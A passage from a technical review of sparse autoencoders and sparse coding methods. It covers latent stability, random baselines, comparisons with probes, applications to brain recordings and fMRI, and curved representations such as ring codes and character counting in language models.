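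| Type | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Batch TopK | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

In this comparison, the types that reconstructed activity best were also the least stable. Longer training improved stability, but about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

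Removing four unstable latents did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing one stable latent, although the four-to-one ratio roughly offset the fact that unstable latents were active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents.

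Unstable latents from different runs spanned nearly the same subspace, so they were not simply noise, but each run divided that subspace differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial activity in 32 dimensions, in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The spark condition would suggest this, since any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. The result also resembles factor analysis, where the data determine the subspace but not the axes within it.

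To get a more stable dictionary, the researchers pooled the latents from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly retrained the result. The retrained dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds partly because the difference between two types of autoencoder may be smaller than the difference between two runs of the same type. Few published comparisons have checked for this.

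Changing the training data is a harder test than changing the seed. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders on five different collections of text and found that pairs of dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. For principal components, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. Sparse dictionaries thus depend on the training data, but much less than principal components do.

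### Controls with random networks and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scored automatic explanations of latents from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from copies with random weights. To score each explanation, a language model used it to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent.

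In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. Both fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced the vector for each input token with fresh noise at every occurrence. The scores therefore depend on consistent structure in the text, which a random network can pass on to its activations without learning anything. Bricken and colleagues had found a clearer difference between trained and random networks in an earlier control with a scrambled one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in small models, but it narrowed in larger ones.

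The latents did differ between random and trained networks. In random networks, they typically responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. Latents from random networks were also less stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared across seeds, though many still had convincing explanations.

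Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. Using a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, they fixed either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values. In a milder version, the decoder vectors could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
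| Accuracy of explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one attribute without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Because these gaps are so small, a good score can't establish that a dictionary has found the right directions. The gaps don't show that training learns nothing, however, because each baseline still trains part of the autoencoder. The milder baseline also leaves considerable room for learning, since a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that point.

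### Comparisons with probes

Researchers can test SAE latents without settling which features are real. If the latents match the concepts a model uses, they should make those concepts easier to detect, especially when data are scarce or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page.

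For each task, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then trained a classifier on them. The alternatives, which used the model's activations directly, included logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network. To imitate a practitioner's choice, the researchers picked whichever method did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. They did this with and without the SAE classifiers among the options.

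With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these classifiers slightly lowered average test performance. They brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. When some of the training labels were wrong, ordinary logistic regression also did better on average in a direct comparison. SAE classifiers often did worse when the test data differed from the training data, for example when the researchers changed the language. Simpler methods found mislabelled examples and misleading correlations in the datasets about as well as the latents, which had at first seemed useful for this.

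These comparisons used dictionaries available in early 2025. The iterative autoencoders of 2026 identified concepts from single latents somewhat better than other autoencoders did, but that is a lower standard than outperforming a probe trained on the whole activity vector.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Defenders of SAEs argue that such tests measure the wrong ability. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) points out that the negative results come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept. The paper proposes using autoencoders to look for unsuspected sources of bias in a model's output or unknown predictors of health outcomes. An unstable dictionary can still be useful for this, because researchers can test each suggestion separately. But they cannot conclude that a concept is absent because no latent represents it.

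*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) illustrates both sides of the argument with a network trained on particle physics data. Without using labels, an autoencoder found separate latents for clean and auxiliary detector activity, which PCA had combined in its tenth component. A linear probe predicted errors in the reconstructed direction of a particle with a score of 0.925, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but no single latent passed the researchers' tests for the same quantity.

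## Sparse methods applied to brain data

Brain recordings provide much less data for sparse methods than artificial networks do. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activity vectors from 512 units. A recent brain-imaging study had 200 rows of data, one for each sentence its participants heard, and a study of worms covered about 50 neurons per animal. Noise makes the shortage worse, because a method that reconstructs a brain recording perfectly also fits the noise, and an overcomplete dictionary has many spare atoms that can fit it.

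Latents are also harder to test in brain recordings, because setting one to zero changes only the recorded data, not the brain's activity. Researchers have therefore made stronger assumptions, such as that directions are orthogonal or that event times are known, or have learned the dictionary from an artificial network and used the brain data only to fit a regression.

### Sparse Component Analysis

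Rotating the principal axes of a recording leaves the fit unchanged, so analysts need another reason to prefer one set of axes. In *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, published in *Neuron* in 2026, Zimnik, An and colleagues use sparseness over time to choose the axes. Their method, Sparse Component Analysis (SCA), did not come from language-model research. Glaser presented it at an online conference in *Sparse Component Analysis* (2022), the year before the first results on language models.

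SCA computes each code as a linear function of the activity, zₜ = Uxₜ. Leaving out constant offsets, it minimises

Σₜ wₜ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λₛ Σₜ Σₖ |zₖ(t)| + λₒ ‖DᵀD − I‖².

The first term is the reconstruction error. The weights wₜ stop moments with high firing rates, such as those during a movement, from counting more than quieter ones. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty. The columns of D have length one, so the third term is the sum of the squared dot products between different columns, which is zero when all the columns are orthogonal to each other.

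SCA uses the same sparsity penalty as an autoencoder, but the penalty has a different effect because SCA has fewer latents than there are neurons. It makes each latent inactive for much of the recording, rather than selecting a few atoms from thousands. Every neuron can still contribute to every latent, which suits populations with mixed selectivity. Sparse PCA, an older method, instead finds directions that involve only a few neurons.

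To see how the penalty determines the rotation, suppose one process moves activity along d₁ with strength 1 for 100 milliseconds, and then a second moves it along d₂ with the same strength for another 100. The codes are (1, 0) and then (0, 1), so the penalty is 1 at each moment. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes both entries ±0.71 throughout, which raises the penalty to 1.41 without changing the other two terms. PCA would instead subtract the mean code, (½, ½), and return an axis along (1, −1), which mixes the two processes.

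SCA can separate processes that overlap, but only up to a point. If they overlap for τ milliseconds, the original codes still have a total penalty of 200, because each latent is active for 100 milliseconds. After the rotation, the penalty is √2 whenever at least one process is active, which is for 200 − τ milliseconds. The rotated total, √2(200 − τ), is less than 200 once τ exceeds about 58.6. SCA then returns one latent for what the processes have in common and another for their difference. Zimnik and colleagues accept this limit because it is unclear whether two processes that nearly always occur together should count as separate.

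#### Reaching

The most thorough test used recordings from monkey motor cortex. On each trial, a monkey saw one of eight targets, waited for a signal, reached to the target and held its hand there, then returned to the centre when it chose to. The researchers subtracted each neuron's average activity across the eight targets and set the number of latents to eight. They gave the method no information about when each phase of the task began.

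Two latents were active mainly while the monkey prepared the outward reach, three during the reach, and two while it held its hand at the target. The eighth was active only before the return. The three movement latents were also active during the return, with the order of the targets reversed. The principal components, like single neurons, mixed preparation, movement and posture.

SCA explained nearly the same variance as PCA with the same weights and predicted held-out neurons equally well, so it had found a similar subspace with different axes. To assess the axes, the researchers used the known timing of the task to construct separate subspaces for preparation, movement and posture, then reconstructed each latent from whichever of the three worked best. The average R² was 0.93 for SCA, 0.79 for PCA and 0.72 for randomly rotated principal components, so by this measure PCA did little better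 than random rotation. Dividing the task only into preparation and movement would have mixed movement with posture, which researchers had only recently recognised as distinct.

The orthogonality term mattered when the researchers specified too many latents. Without it, SCA split outward and return reaches into largely separate latents, although a direct comparison showed that the subspaces for the two reaches overlapped considerably. Independent component analysis did the same. This resembles the feature splitting that wide dictionaries produce in language models.

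Other methods that favour sparse latents also separated the phases. On a score of how strongly each latent was concentrated in one phase, non-negative matrix factorisation and SCA both scored 1.30, PCA followed by a sparsifying rotation scored 1.12, and independent component analysis scored 1.05. But non-negative matrix factorisation explained much less variance, because it cannot represent both increases and decreases from a baseline. SCA's advantage over PCA therefore comes more from favouring sparseness than from its particular formula.

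#### Cycling, mating and an artificial network

| Data | What the latents separated |
|---|---|
| Monkeys turning a pedal with one hand | Preparation, steady pedalling, stopping and posture |
| Monkeys pedalling with either hand or both | Left arm and right arm, with a few latents for both together |
| Eight male worms (*C. elegans*) mating | Single behaviours, such as turning or copulation |
| Artificial network trained on 15 tasks | The relevant stimulus, the decision and the timing of the response |

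In the one-handed task, the stopping latents became active about half a second before the movement ended, which earlier studies had not described. Movements of four and seven cycles used the same latents, but steady pedalling lasted longer in the seven-cycle movements. In the two-handed task, most neurons responded to both arms, yet the latents for the two arms were almost entirely separate. Both sets were active when the arms moved together, but the total variance was lower than the sum of the variances when each arm moved alone.

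The worm data allow a better check on interpretation, because researchers can identify individual neurons and already know what some of them do. One latent followed turning and relied heavily on PVV, a neuron that earlier work had found to drive turning. The average correlation between a latent and its best-matched behaviour was 0.47 for SCA and 0.37 for PCA.

Zimnik and colleagues also built a nonlinear version, which replaces the matrix D with a small network. On the one-handed cycling data, it needed 10 latents to reach an R² of 0.7 on held-out data, while the linear version needed 40. Many neurons fired rhythmically, but their firing rates could not fall below zero, and a linear method needs extra latents to describe the resulting distortion.

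Latents that are active at different times may not be separate computations. A single process could move through several orthogonal directions in turn, as it would in neurons that fire in a fixed order. Its stages would then also be sparse over time, and SCA could return them as separate latents. Two results reduce this concern. SCA applied only to the delay before a reach did not divide that period into stages any more than PCA did, and SCA recovered oscillating latents from an artificial network known to use oscillations. To show that two latents reflect separate processes, though, an experimenter would have to change the timing of one without changing the timing of the other.

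### Autoencoders trained on recordings

Many models of neural data decode behaviour well but have latents that nobody can interpret. To address this, *NLDisco: A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* (2025) presents software that trains sparse encoder-decoder networks on various kinds of recordings, an approach taken directly from work on language models. Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina validated the software on a synthetic dataset, where it recovered the features they had built in.

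Success on synthetic data shows that the software works when the data fit its assumptions, which is weaker evidence than a result on a real recording. Korznikov and colleagues' tests also showed how much the recovery of known features can vary between types of autoencoder. Real recordings have no list of true features, so users of NLDisco look for latents that correspond to measured behavioural or environmental variables. A latent without a match could be noise or represent something the experiment didn't record, and it may not be possible to tell which from the recording alone.

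### Separating overlapping events

Slow signals create a different problem. If a single event affects the signal for a second, an ordinary autoencoder treats each moment in that second as a separate input. Convolutional sparse coding describes the whole response with one entry in the code. For a single recorded signal,

x(t) ≈ Σₖ Σₛ zₖ(s) hₖ(t − s),

where hₖ is a kernel, the typical time course of the response to one kind of event, and zₖ(s) is the strength of such an event at time s. If the kernel is (2, 1) and events with strengths 1 and 3 occur at two successive moments, the signal is (2, 7, 3). The value 7 combines the end of the first response with the start of the second.

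Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a sparse coding method called DUNL. The layers of its encoder network carry out the steps of an iterative search for the sparse code, much as in Gregor and LeCun's network. The method works on single neurons and single trials, and Ba and collaborators have used it to separate the responses of dopamine neurons into two components, one for the value of a stimulus and one for its salience.

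The problem is much easier when event times are known. *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* supplied the times of odour pulses and learned one kernel for each neuron in the olfactory cortex, so the encoder had to find only the strength of the response to each pulse. With bins of 50 milliseconds, a one-second kernel has only 20 values to estimate.

Costa, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments*, recorded light signals from dopamine axons, the fibres through which dopamine neurons send their output, while a mouse freely explored several objects in a box. They had no list of events for these recordings. They hypothesised that axons in the ventral striatum carry only information about value, while those in the dorsal striatum also carry signals about other events, such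 as movement and threat.

The researchers compared reconstruction errors for different numbers of kernels and levels of sparsity. The most stable fit used one kernel in the ventral striatum and two in the dorsal striatum, consistent with the hypothesis. But the number of kernels does not show what they represent, because a single kind of event could also require two kernels if its response were sometimes brief and sometimes prolonged. Evidence that the second dorsal kernel occurs with movement or threat would support the hypothesis more directly, and data from more animals would show whether the difference between the regions is general.

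### An autoencoder inside a model of neural data

Another way to deal with the shortage of data is to train a large network on many recordings and then apply an autoencoder to that network. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) used POYO+, a transformer trained to predict stimuli and behaviour from calcium imaging of the visual cortex in 256 mice. Near its output, POYO+ represents each moment as a vector of 64 values. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 192 latents on these vectors and inserted it before the final prediction step.

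The best version kept 20 latents active and explained 88.5% of the variance in the vectors. Inserting an autoencoder modestly reduced POYO+'s decoding performance. Accuracy fell from about 45% but stayed above 40% for both the direction and the temporal frequency of moving gratings (chance was 12.5% for direction and 20% for frequency). For running speed, R² fell from about 0.57 to 0.52.

The latents were more selective than the original 64 values. There were 40 combinations of direction and frequency, and the median latent was strongly associated with 40% of them, compared with 90% for the original values. Some of this selectivity follows from the design, because only 20 of the 192 latents are active at once, so a latent is active only about 10% of the time on average. A comparison with an untrained autoencoder would show how much of the selectivity comes from the design. The associations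 were also measured with the directions and frequencies that POYO+ predicted, which were often wrong, instead of those of the gratings the mice saw.

Removing the latents for gratings at 0 degrees made the model worse mainly on that direction. Removing latents associated with one type of inhibitory neuron, called SST, reduced the accuracy of identifying SST cells from 0.73 to 0.56, with no significant effect on another type, VIP. SST accuracy did not fall further partly because some latents carried information about both types. These tests are as easy to run as those on a language model, but they only show how the decoder, POYO+, uses the recordings. The mouse's brain might use the same activity differently or not at all.

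### Language-model latents as predictors of brain responses

Researchers can also use a dictionary learned from a language model's activations to predict brain activity. They give the model the same sentences that people hear, then fit a regression to predict each person's brain responses. Regressions on the raw activations can predict well, but they have thousands of weights on uninterpretable coordinates, so researchers can learn little from the weights about what a brain area responds to.

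*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used sparse latents instead of activations to predict brain responses. Eight people had listened to 200 sentences, three times each, in a 7-tesla MRI scanner, which measures blood oxygen in small volumes called voxels. The researchers ran the same sentences through Gemma-2-2B and averaged each latent over the tokens of a sentence. For each voxel, one regression selected a few latents and a second regression fitted their weights. The second regression always included surprisal, the average negative log probability of the sentence's tokens, as a measure of how hard the sentence was to process.

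They compared the 2,304 coordinates of the residual stream with two published dictionaries. One was an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder with about 16,000 latents. The other was a Matryoshka autoencoder with about 32,000 latents in five nested sets. The first set has to give a rough reconstruction by itself, and each later set adds detail that the earlier ones missed.

The Matryoshka latents predicted brain responses about as well as the full activations, with an average of only 18 latents per voxel in the initial analysis. The JumpReLU latents did somewhat worse. The sparse dictionary made the regressions much easier to interpret but no more accurate. For voxels that responded most to sentences that were hard to process, neither kind of activation significantly improved predictions over surprisal alone.

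Predicting the responses of voxels that preferred abstract sentences required features besides surprisal. Of 160 such voxels, the regressions selected a latent for scenery in 156, with a negative weight, and one for emotions and relationships in 144, with a positive weight. Earlier work had described these voxels as one end of a principal component that ran from concrete to abstract. The two ends were not exact opposites, because a latent for people and events reduced the predicted response of abstract voxels but did not reliably predict the response of concrete ones.

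#### Voxels that the principal components missed

The researchers also examined voxels that responded reliably to sentences but followed neither of the two main principal components. Most remained hard to predict, but 32 of the first 160 formed a group that responded to content about people. The researchers found others with the same pattern among 1,490 more voxels. In the five participants with enough of these voxels to analyse, 143 of 178 (80%) lay in a region of the left hemisphere associated with reasoning about other people's thoughts. Among voxels that the same latents predicted well but with different signs, only 20 of 86 (23%) lay in that region.

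The researchers did not use anatomy to select these voxels, so the voxels' location independently supports the interpretation. But they did not run the standard task for locating that region in each participant, and three of the eight participants did not clearly show the pattern.

#### General and specific latents

Across 2,296 voxels in the brain's language areas, the regressions used 828 different latents. They disproportionately used the first 128 in the Matryoshka dictionary, which are its most general and make up 0.4% of its latents. One possible explanation is that brains and language models organise language by similar broad distinctions. Another, which Lepori and colleagues acknowledge, is that more specific responses may average out because each voxel combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

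The number of sentences also limits the conclusions. With 200 sentences and 32,000 latents, some latents will match a response by chance. Cross-validation guards against overestimating accuracy, but agreement among the eight participants is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all heard the same sentences and the same chance matches could appear in all of them. However, two other datasets, with different people and material, confirmed that surprisal explained more of the predictable response in frontal areas than in temporal ones.

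Averaging over tokens can change what a latent measures, too. Two of the frequently selected latents were active on the first token of every sentence. If such a latent has the value a on that token and zero elsewhere, its average over n tokens is a/n, which measures the sentence's length in tokens. All the sentences had the same number of words, but uncommon words often split into several tokens, so the two averages partly tracked how common the words were.

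Lepori and colleagues argue that they need sparse autoencoder latents only as interpretable predictors of brain responses. Their work is therefore not subject, they argue, to the frequent criticism that these latents may not affect the language model's behaviour.

### Can superposition hide similarity?

If networks store features in superposition, comparing their raw activations with each other or with brains may understate how much they have in common. Suppose a unit in one network responds to a single feature, and the most similar unit in another responds equally to that feature and two others, all independent and with equal variance. The correlation between the two units is 1/√3, or about 0.58, even if both networks represent the same features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that mixing n features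 in this way reduces the correlation to 1/√n.

Regression is more flexible because it can combine units, but it can also miss what two systems share. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features, z₁ and z₂, share one unit, and each is present with probability 0.01. If one system's activity is z₁ − z₂ and another's is z₁ + z₂, the two are uncorrelated, so linear regression predicts none of the variance in the second. But splitting the first system's activity by sign into two non-negative latents and adding them predicts about 98% of that variance. Only the first system needs a sparse code, since regression can recombine the recovered features to match the second.

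Longon and colleagues tested these ideas on pairs of small networks that compressed 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Matching latents instead of units sharply raised similarity for the two larger sizes but lowered it for the smallest, where the networks had fewer features in common. In two copies of the image network ResNet50 trained from different starting weights, matching latents raised the similarity of a deep layer but lowered that of an intermediate one. Errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction can evidently outweigh the benefit of matching latents.

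They then predicted fMRI responses in the visual cortex of people who had each seen 10,000 images three times. Even this large dataset was too small to train a reliable autoencoder on the brain responses, so they replaced only the networks' activations. This improved predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. The improvement is consistent with hidden similarity, but the autoencoder's nonlinear encoder might also have created useful predictors that the network did not contain. Lepori and colleagues found no comparable gain with language-model latents, so the benefit may depend on the network, the dictionary or the kind of stimulus.

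*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives formulas for how much superposition lowers scores from two other common measures, linear regression and representational similarity analysis. Lampinen and colleagues had found that an easy feature with high variance can make two systems look more alike than they are. Superposition can make them look less alike than they are, and researchers cannot tell from a single similarity score which error has occurred.

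fMRI data may be too limited for a large dictionary, but researchers can still look for a small number of sparse components. *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* reports components for faces, places, bodies, text and food in the ventral visual stream, which runs along the underside of the brain. Components in the lateral stream responded to social interactions, implied motion and hand actions, while some in the dorsal stream were harder to interpret. When compared with the brain through such components, standard image networks resembled the ventral stream more than the other two. This method distinguished the streams more clearly than a conventional comparison of the whole population's activity.

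## Continuous variables and curved representations

Faces, places and hand actions are separate kinds of content, so it makes sense to give each its own component. Positions, angles and counts instead vary along a continuum, where neighbouring values are similar. Brains and artificial networks often represent such a variable along a curve that bends through several dimensions. PCA describes the curve with several axes that have to be interpreted together, while a sparse dictionary uses separate components that each cover a short stretch of it.

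### A ring described by both methods

Neurons with evenly spaced preferred directions represent an animal's heading as a ring of activity vectors. Suppose each neuron's response falls off on either side of its preferred direction along a Gaussian curve, whose width σ is a fraction of a full turn. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, calculated what PCA returns. As with moments arranged in a loop, the components are sines and cosines, here of the heading. Each component that completes p cycles per turn has a variance proportional to

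exp(−4π²σ²p²).

With σ = 0.1, or 36 degrees, the components with one cycle explain 74% of the variance, those with two cycles 23% and those with three cycles 3%. Explaining 95% of the variance takes four components. With σ = 0.02, or about 7 degrees, it takes 22 components, although the variable is still a single angle. The number of components needed grows in proportion to 1/σ.

Sparse coding has a different difficulty, because its L1 penalty favors adding atoms even after the reconstruction is perfect. This happens even on the simplest ring, the points (cos θ, sin θ), where four atoms pointing up, down, left and right reconstruct every point exactly with a non-negative code. A point on one of the atoms has a penalty of 1, but a point halfway between two atoms needs a strength of 0.71 on each, for a penalty of 1.41. Averaged over the ring, the penalty is 1.27 with four evenly spaced atoms,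 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. As atoms are added, each one is active on a shorter arc.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed this tiling when they trained autoencoders on a circle. They worry that a common curve could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, because a single curved feature took up most of the latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped tiling and the loss soon levelled off. Researchers do not yet know which case real networks resemble.

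### Place cells, head direction and grid cells

The brain has well-known codes of this kind. A place cell in the hippocampus fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings, and a population of these cells together covers the whole area. The activity of head-direction cells forms the ring described above. Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues reproduce mouse recordings from 2019 in which the activity's position on the ring matched the animal's heading while it was awake. During non-REM sleep, the activity of the same neurons no longer followed this one-dimensional path.

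Grid cells, found in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fire at many places on a regular lattice. Cells with the same spacing differ only in where their lattice is centred. When the animal moves by one full spacing along either of two lattice directions, these cells' joint activity returns to the same state. Two circular coordinates therefore describe position within the lattice, and the activity vectors form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A common idealisation is that each cell's firing map is the sum of three waves at 60 degrees to one another. Each wave contributes a sine and a cosine, so the torus spans six dimensions, although its intrinsic dimension is 2.

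The gap between the two kinds of dimension widens quickly with more variables, because every combination of frequencies adds a component. With σ = 0.1 for each variable, explaining 95% of the variance takes four components for one circular variable and 24 for two. De and Chaudhuri calculated that eight variables with broad tuning require more than 600,000. They assumed no noise and unlimited data, so better recordings would not solve the problem. They also proved that the number of components grows exponentially with the number of variables when a neuron's response is the product of its responses to separate variables, even if the tuning is not narrow.

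PCA has nevertheless been useful in many experiments, and De and Chaudhuri suggest that this is partly because simple laboratory tasks keep neural activity low-dimensional. Brain areas may also use different codes, and De and Chaudhuri's results apply more naturally to sensory areas and the hippocampus than to motor cortex. Broad tuning to one variable causes few problems for PCA. When Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 225 hippocampal cells from a mouse running around a circular track, PCA, another linear method and five nonlinear methods all showed a cyclic pattern and decoded the mouse's position about equally well.

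### How a language model tracks the length of a line

The most detailed study of a curve in a language model is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line in text with a fixed maximum width. The model receives text as tokens, which are not labelled with their lengths in characters. To predict a line break, it has to combine the number of characters so far, the line width and the length of the next word. In one prompt, the current line has 42 characters, lines hold at most 50, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, including its space and full stop.

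The researchers removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. After layer 1, a linear probe predicted the number of characters since the last break with an R² of 0.985. Further analysis showed that the count lies along a curve, although the probe's accuracy could suggest a single direction. The researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2 separately for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components explained 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix when projected onto the first three components.

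Ten of a crosscoder's 10 million latents responded to the character count, each over a limited range, and two were active at once for most counts. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widened at higher counts, as they do in animals' perception of number. Gurnee and colleagues compare these latents to place cells. Reconstructing the activity from the ten latents gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the atoms.

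Dictionaries of different sizes produced similar ranges, which suggests that the runaway tiling Michaud and colleagues feared does not happen here. However, some latents split by line width. Three responded to roughly the same counts, but one responded more strongly to long lines and another to nearly full lines.

#### Why a curve helps

A curve lets the model compare two numbers with a simple operation. Suppose the count i and the line width k are represented at angles ωi and ωk on a ring. An attention head multiplies one vector by a matrix and takes its dot product with the other. If the matrix rotates the count by ωε, the result is

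cos(ω(k − i − ε)),

which is largest when ε characters remain, whatever the width, as long as the numbers stay within one turn. If both numbers were lengths along a line, a matrix could only rescale them, and their product would have no peak at any particular distance from the end.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way on the model's more complicated curves. These "boundary heads" align each count with a slightly larger line width, so they attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. A single head would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets together distinguish values across the whole range.

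In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next token in nearly orthogonal subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate tokens that fit on the line from those that do not. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Many heads together produce the curve. In the first layer, the output of each counting head is almost one-dimensional, and only the sum of several outputs is curved. Five heads in that layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers raised it to 0.97.

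#### Interventions

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers removed the leading principal components of the count averages from one early layer. This substantially increased the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average activity for the true count and added the average for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether the model predicted a line break.

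Some counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to computer code. In another test, the researchers used this finding and inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, which diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction. Most of 180 other two-character insertions had moderate effects. The few very disruptive ones mostly resembled code or delimiters, and an insertion's effect on the prediction correlated with how much it diverted the heads' attention.

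Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions but made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They learned from the latents what to look for. However, describing a boundary head in terms of latents requires a long list of interactions between count latents and width latents, while the geometric description of the same computation is a single twist of the curve. The researchers call the extra complexity of the latent description a "complexity tax". The geometric description took them much more time, and it was possible only because they already knew which variable to measure.

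### Replication in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study on open-weight models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Layer with the best probe | R² of that probe | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
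| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7%, depending on size | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Pythia-410m did far better than the largest GPT-2, so size alone does not explain the differences. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more. In published dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, some latents responded to limited ranges of positions, and the peaks of the top 20 latents covered almost the whole line. Projecting the averages onto the directions of selected latents preserved most of the curve in both models, but less in GPT-2.

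Unlike in Haiku, the count in the open models was easiest to read in later layers, and three components were usually enough to describe the curve. The second difference may come partly from the data, because T-Tech used a single line width. This means the number of characters used also determines the number remaining, so a probe could be decoding either. T-Tech did not intervene on the activity, so its results show that the information is present but not that the models use it to break lines.

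### Telling a real curve from an effect of smoothness

PCA can produce simple curves from a smooth ordered sequence, such as the Lissajous curves it produces from random walks. In the three strongest models T-Tech examined this way, the averages rotated in the plane of the first two components with a fitted period of about 155 positions, almost exactly the length of the lines. This match doesn't show that the models count in cycles of 155, because the leading components of any smooth sequence turn through a large part of a circle over its length.

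Varying the line width would be more informative. If the curve represents a count, the average for 40 characters should fall in the same place for lines of 80 and 150 characters, whichever set the axes are fitted to. If the curve represents the fraction of the line already used, the average for 40 characters out of 80 should fall in the same place as the average for 75 out of 150.

A useful test for brain recordings is whether activity returns to the same state when the variable returns to the same value. Slow change alone would not make activity similar at two moments several minutes apart, so if the activity vectors match whenever the animal faces the same way, smoothness over time cannot explain the ring. Many turns at different speeds and in both directions provide this test, but a single slow turn does not.

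It also helps to look at similarities before PCA. In Haiku, the similarity between the averages for two counts falls as the counts move apart, becomes negative, and then rises above zero again, a rebound that a random walk lacks. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and show that it arises when many vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions. An analyst can create the same pattern by discarding all but a few principal components, but the averages, probe vectors and atoms in Haiku have it in the full space, which suggests that the model itself has compressed them.

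Interventions can test whether the shape matters. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved activity in Llama 3.1 8B between the averages for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the probabilities of related words changed smoothly. However, a straight path and a curved one are almost the same between close neighbours. Moving from Monday to Thursday would be a better test, because only the path along the curve should make Tuesday and Wednesday the most likely answers on the way.

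### Nonlinear embeddings and tests for loops

Nonlinear methods are designed to recover the curve directly. Isomap connects each activity vector to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between any two points as the shortest path through these connections. It then chooses coordinates to preserve those distances. On a ring of radius 1, opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line but π apart along the ring. Isomap can use path distances to unroll a rolled-up sheet, but a few false connections between neighbouring layers can distort the whole result.

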